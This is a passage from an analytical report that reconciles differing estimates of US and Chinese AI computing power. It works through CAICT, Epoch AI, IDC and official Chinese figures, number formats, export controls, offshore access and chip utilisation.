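Removing ordinary servers from CAICT's count does not reveal a large hidden American lead in AI. For 2021, CAICT put the two countries almost level overall but gave China 45 percent of AI computing power and the United States 28 percent. For 2023, removing ordinary servers makes almost no difference, since CAICT's AI shares of 43 and 33 percent give the same ratio of 1.3 as its overall shares.

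Scope has more effect on Epoch AI's shares. If the United States had 75 percent of the 875 EFLOPS of AI computing power that CAICT estimated for the world in 2023, and China had 15 percent, adding CAICT's figures for ordinary servers and supercomputers would bring the American share of all computing power to 61 percent and the Chinese share to 20 percent. The American lead would fall from five to one to about three to one, still far from CAICT's result. This calculation applies shares from 2025 to quantities from 2023, and the effect would be smaller in later years because AI servers supply more of the total.

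Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on server shipments or chip ratings. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, with 45 percent used in the United States, 25 percent in China and 15 percent in Europe. These figures cover both AI and ordinary servers. If AI servers used a fifth of the electricity, and Epoch AI's shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China applied to that fifth, the United States would account for 37.5 percent of the electricity used by ordinary servers and China for 27.5 percent. These shares are close to CAICT's 2023 figures for general-purpose computing power, which are 36 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China.

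The figure of one fifth is only an assumption, but any value between 15 and 25 percent leaves the United States with 35 to 40 percent of the remainder and China with 27 or 28. Using CAICT's AI shares instead of Epoch AI's would give the United States about 46 percent and China about 23, a worse match. Electricity use also depends on cooling, the age of the machines and how heavily they are used, so this comparison can't establish which AI shares are right. It suggests that CAICT's estimate for ordinary servers is reasonable and that the disagreement is mainly about AI.

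### The speed of the average AI server

CAICT doesn't publish the average computing power it assigns to an AI server. Dividing each year's increase in CAICT's total for AI computing power by the number of AI servers shipped gives the estimates below.

| | Increase in AI computing power (EFLOPS) | AI servers shipped | Teraflops per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | 74.5 | 280,000 | 266 |
| World, 2022 | 219 | about 877,000 | 250 |
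| China, 2023 | 110.9 | 330,000 | 336 |
| World, 2023 | 424 | 1,180,000 | 359 |

CAICT thus seems to treat Chinese AI servers as about as fast as the world average. By this calculation, they were 10 percent faster than servers outside China in 2022 and 9 percent slower in 2023. This is an inference, and the shipment counts may come from firms that define an AI server differently. The calculation also ignores the old servers that drop out of the six-year window each year. That hardly matters for China. Its six-year total rose from about 820,000 to 1.14 million in 2023, so only about 10,000 machines dropped out.

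AI servers vary so much in computing power that equal averages for the two countries would be surprising. A server with eight H100s is rated at about 7,900 teraflops in FP16. Even if CAICT halved that rating to convert it to FP32, the server would have as much computing power as eleven average servers from 2023. A country that buys many such servers can have several times as much computing power as one that buys the same number of cheaper servers.

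Spending suggests that Chinese buyers got cheaper servers than buyers elsewhere. The market data in CAICT's January 2025 edition imply an average price of about $28,000 for an AI server in China in 2023 and $44,000 elsewhere. China accounted for 28 percent of the servers shipped that year and 26 percent of the increase in computing power, but only 20 percent of the spending. In 2022 it had 32 percent of the servers, 34 percent of the increase and about 25 percent of the spending. In both years, China's share of the increase in CAICT's estimate of computing power was closer to its share of servers than to its share of spending.

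Nvidia's accounts support the lower figure for 2023. Epoch AI attributes about 20 percent of the company's AI revenue through late 2023 to the A800 and H800, the chips it made for the Chinese market.

Price is only a rough guide to speed, but it can be used to adjust CAICT's estimate. If CAICT had divided the world's growth in 2022 and 2023 according to spending, China's share of AI computing power at the end of 2023 would have been about 28 percent instead of 33. That is noticeably lower, but still far from Epoch AI's figures.

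### Number formats

Comparing chips in FP32 can understate the gains from newer hardware. Nvidia rates its V100, an AI chip from 2017, at 15.7 teraflops in FP32 and 125 in FP16. For the A100, released in 2020, the ratings are 19.5 and 312. The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in FP16 but only 1.2 times as fast in FP32, so a country that had replaced its V100s with A100s would seem to have gained little. The effect does not apply to every new chip. The H100, at 67 and 989 teraflops, is a little over three times as fast as the A100 in either format.

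CAICT probably doesn't use the FP32 speeds on chip data sheets in its unpublished conversion from FP16 to FP32. At the A100's listed speed of 19.5 teraflops, the average Chinese AI server of 2022 would have needed almost 14 A100s to reach 266 teraflops, but a standard training server holds eight.

IDC's data suggest that CAICT used a much smaller factor to convert FP16 ratings to FP32. IDC's FP16 total for China grew about 1.7-fold in 2024, to 725 EFLOPS, so it must have been about 426 EFLOPS at the end of 2023. CAICT's figure for that date is 289 EFLOPS in FP32. If both figures cover the same servers, CAICT divided the FP16 ratings by about 1.5.

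CAICT's conversion would distort the countries' shares of AI computing power only if it treated some chips differently from others, and there is no sign that it did. Number format matters more in Epoch AI's cluster data, where China's share is 15 percent in FP16 but at most 11 percent in H100-equivalents. The lower figure slightly widens the disagreement with CAICT.

### Export controls and the American building boom

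CAICT's series ends in December 2023, while Epoch AI's main comparisons describe 2025. In between, China lost access to the fastest chips it had been able to buy legally, and American companies bought more AI hardware than ever.

The US government first restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022 by requiring Nvidia to obtain licences, and it broadened the controls in October. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly but had the same FP16 speeds as the originals. The government banned those too in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Chinese companies could therefore buy chips with nearly full rated speed for most of the period CAICT covers, which makes its high average for Chinese servers in 2023 somewhat easier to believe.

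Nvidia's next chip for China, the much slower H20, went on sale in February 2024. Until April 2025, it brought in roughly 13 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue but made up a much smaller share of the computing power Nvidia sold. Chinese buyers also turned to domestic chips, whose share of the Chinese market rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, according to IDC data that CAICT published in November 2025.

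According to the same data, Chinese buyers purchased more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024. IDC's total for China rose by about 300 EFLOPS that year, which works out to about 110 teraflops per chip, or a ninth of the speed of an H100. Counting chips or servers without considering their speed would make China look much stronger than it was.

The difference in dates can't explain all of the disagreement. By Epoch AI's count, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power raised their share by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but they already owned 63 percent at the start of that period. That left 37 percent for everyone else. If China had 33 percent at the end of 2023, as CAICT estimates, only 4 percent would remain for all other American companies and the rest of the world. The five companies keep some of their chips abroad, but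 they are unlikely to keep many in China, so this changes little.

The estimates may have agreed more closely before the export controls. Pilz and colleagues found that China had about 40 percent of known cluster performance at the start of 2022, close to CAICT's figure of 45 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2021. But they doubt their early figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

### China's official totals in H100-equivalents

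Since 2025 the Chinese government has published totals for AI computing power that are recent enough to compare with Epoch AI's. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) confirms that CCPIT's total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is in FP16. An H100 performs 989 teraflops in FP16, so this is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by that date. China's official total is 8 percent of that number, or 10 percent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI believes were in operation. Those percentages are close to Epoch AI's estimates for China and far below CAICT's 33 percent for 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of legal Chinese holdings and its median estimate of smuggling add up to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the official total.

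The conversion is approximate. H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so the conversion overcounts any Chinese chip that gains less than an H100 from 8-bit arithmetic. However, the official total may be too low if it omits AI servers outside the facilities that officials count, as the older infrastructure series may have done. The newer series seems more complete, since its total of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 was slightly above IDC's total for the whole country six months earlier.

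Later announcements can be converted in the same way.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS, FP16) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |

A vice minister gave the March figure at a press conference in April. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) omits the number format, but CGTN (2026) gives it as FP16. The figure equals 9.5 percent of Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025, which overstates China's share because other countries also added chips in early 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, China's share was about 8 percent in March and 7 percent in July.

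The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* shows how misleading the 1,882 EFLOPS figure can be. The 6,000 in the title comes from comparing this figure, an FP16 rating, with the performance of China's systems on the TOP500 list, which is measured in 64-bit arithmetic. The article then converts the figure to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the TOP500's standard, which makes the gap 8 to 16 times smaller. Much of the remaining gap is due to China's withdrawal from the list and the list's poor coverage of AI clusters everywhere.

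The official series also has weaknesses. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) attributes the June 2026 total to the industry ministry, while *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) attributes the July total to the National Data Administration. The 12 percent jump in one month may partly reflect the change of agency.

The total also doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that China's entire legal stock was only about a million at the end of that year, so officials probably added existing facilities to the count as well as new ones. Between March and July 2026, the total grew by about 570 EFLOPS, but the part connected to a national monitoring platform grew by only 80, from 1,370 to 1,450.

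These totals allow a rough estimate of how much the difference in dates explains. China's AI computing power grew about 3.7-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, based on IDC's figure for the first date and the official figure for the second. At 2.5-fold a year, the world's grew more than sixfold over the same period. China's share would therefore have fallen by about 40 percent, which would lower CAICT's 33 percent to 20 percent. Allocating the growth of 2022 and 2023 in proportion to spending lowers it further, to about 17 percent.

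That is still twice the 8 percent that the official total implies. The rest of the gap probably comes from CAICT's world total, which seems too low. At the apparent ratio of 1.5, that total equals about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's figures imply two to three million. CAICT may have underestimated the fastest American servers, including those with chips designed by cloud companies for their own use. By the end of 2025, Google's own chips alone provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

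### Chips abroad and idle chips

Chinese companies can also use computing power that none of the estimates count as Chinese. CAICT and Epoch AI's customs estimate both count hardware by location, and the Chinese total in Epoch AI's ownership data consists mainly of chips sold in China or made by Huawei. All three Chinese totals omit an H100 that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. Offshore computing therefore can't explain why the estimates disagree, but it means that Chinese developers have had more computing power than any of the estimates suggest.

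Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times*'s *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

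Every estimate of computing power here also relies mostly on rated speeds, so differences in actual use can't explain the disagreement either. They do affect how much computing is done with the capacity counted. In its November 2025 report on AI computing centres, CAICT wrote that use varied widely and that centres, particularly those built by local governments and state-owned investors, needed to deliver more value. It also described a tendency to prioritise construction over operation. The report includes busy centres, such as one in Ningbo with utilisation above 80 percent, but gives no national average.

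Chinese officials more often publish the share of data centre racks that contain equipment. This share rose from 58 percent at the end of 2022, according to CAICT's 2023 edition, to 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Zhou and Tang. A full rack may still hold idle machines, so the share is a poor measure of how heavily the chips are used.

Even busy chips fall well short of their rated speed. CAICT found that a cluster is considered fairly good if it turns 40 to 50 percent of its rated speed into useful training work. American clusters lose computing power this way too, and without comparable figures for both countries, nobody can say whether the American lead in work done is larger or smaller than the lead in rated speed.
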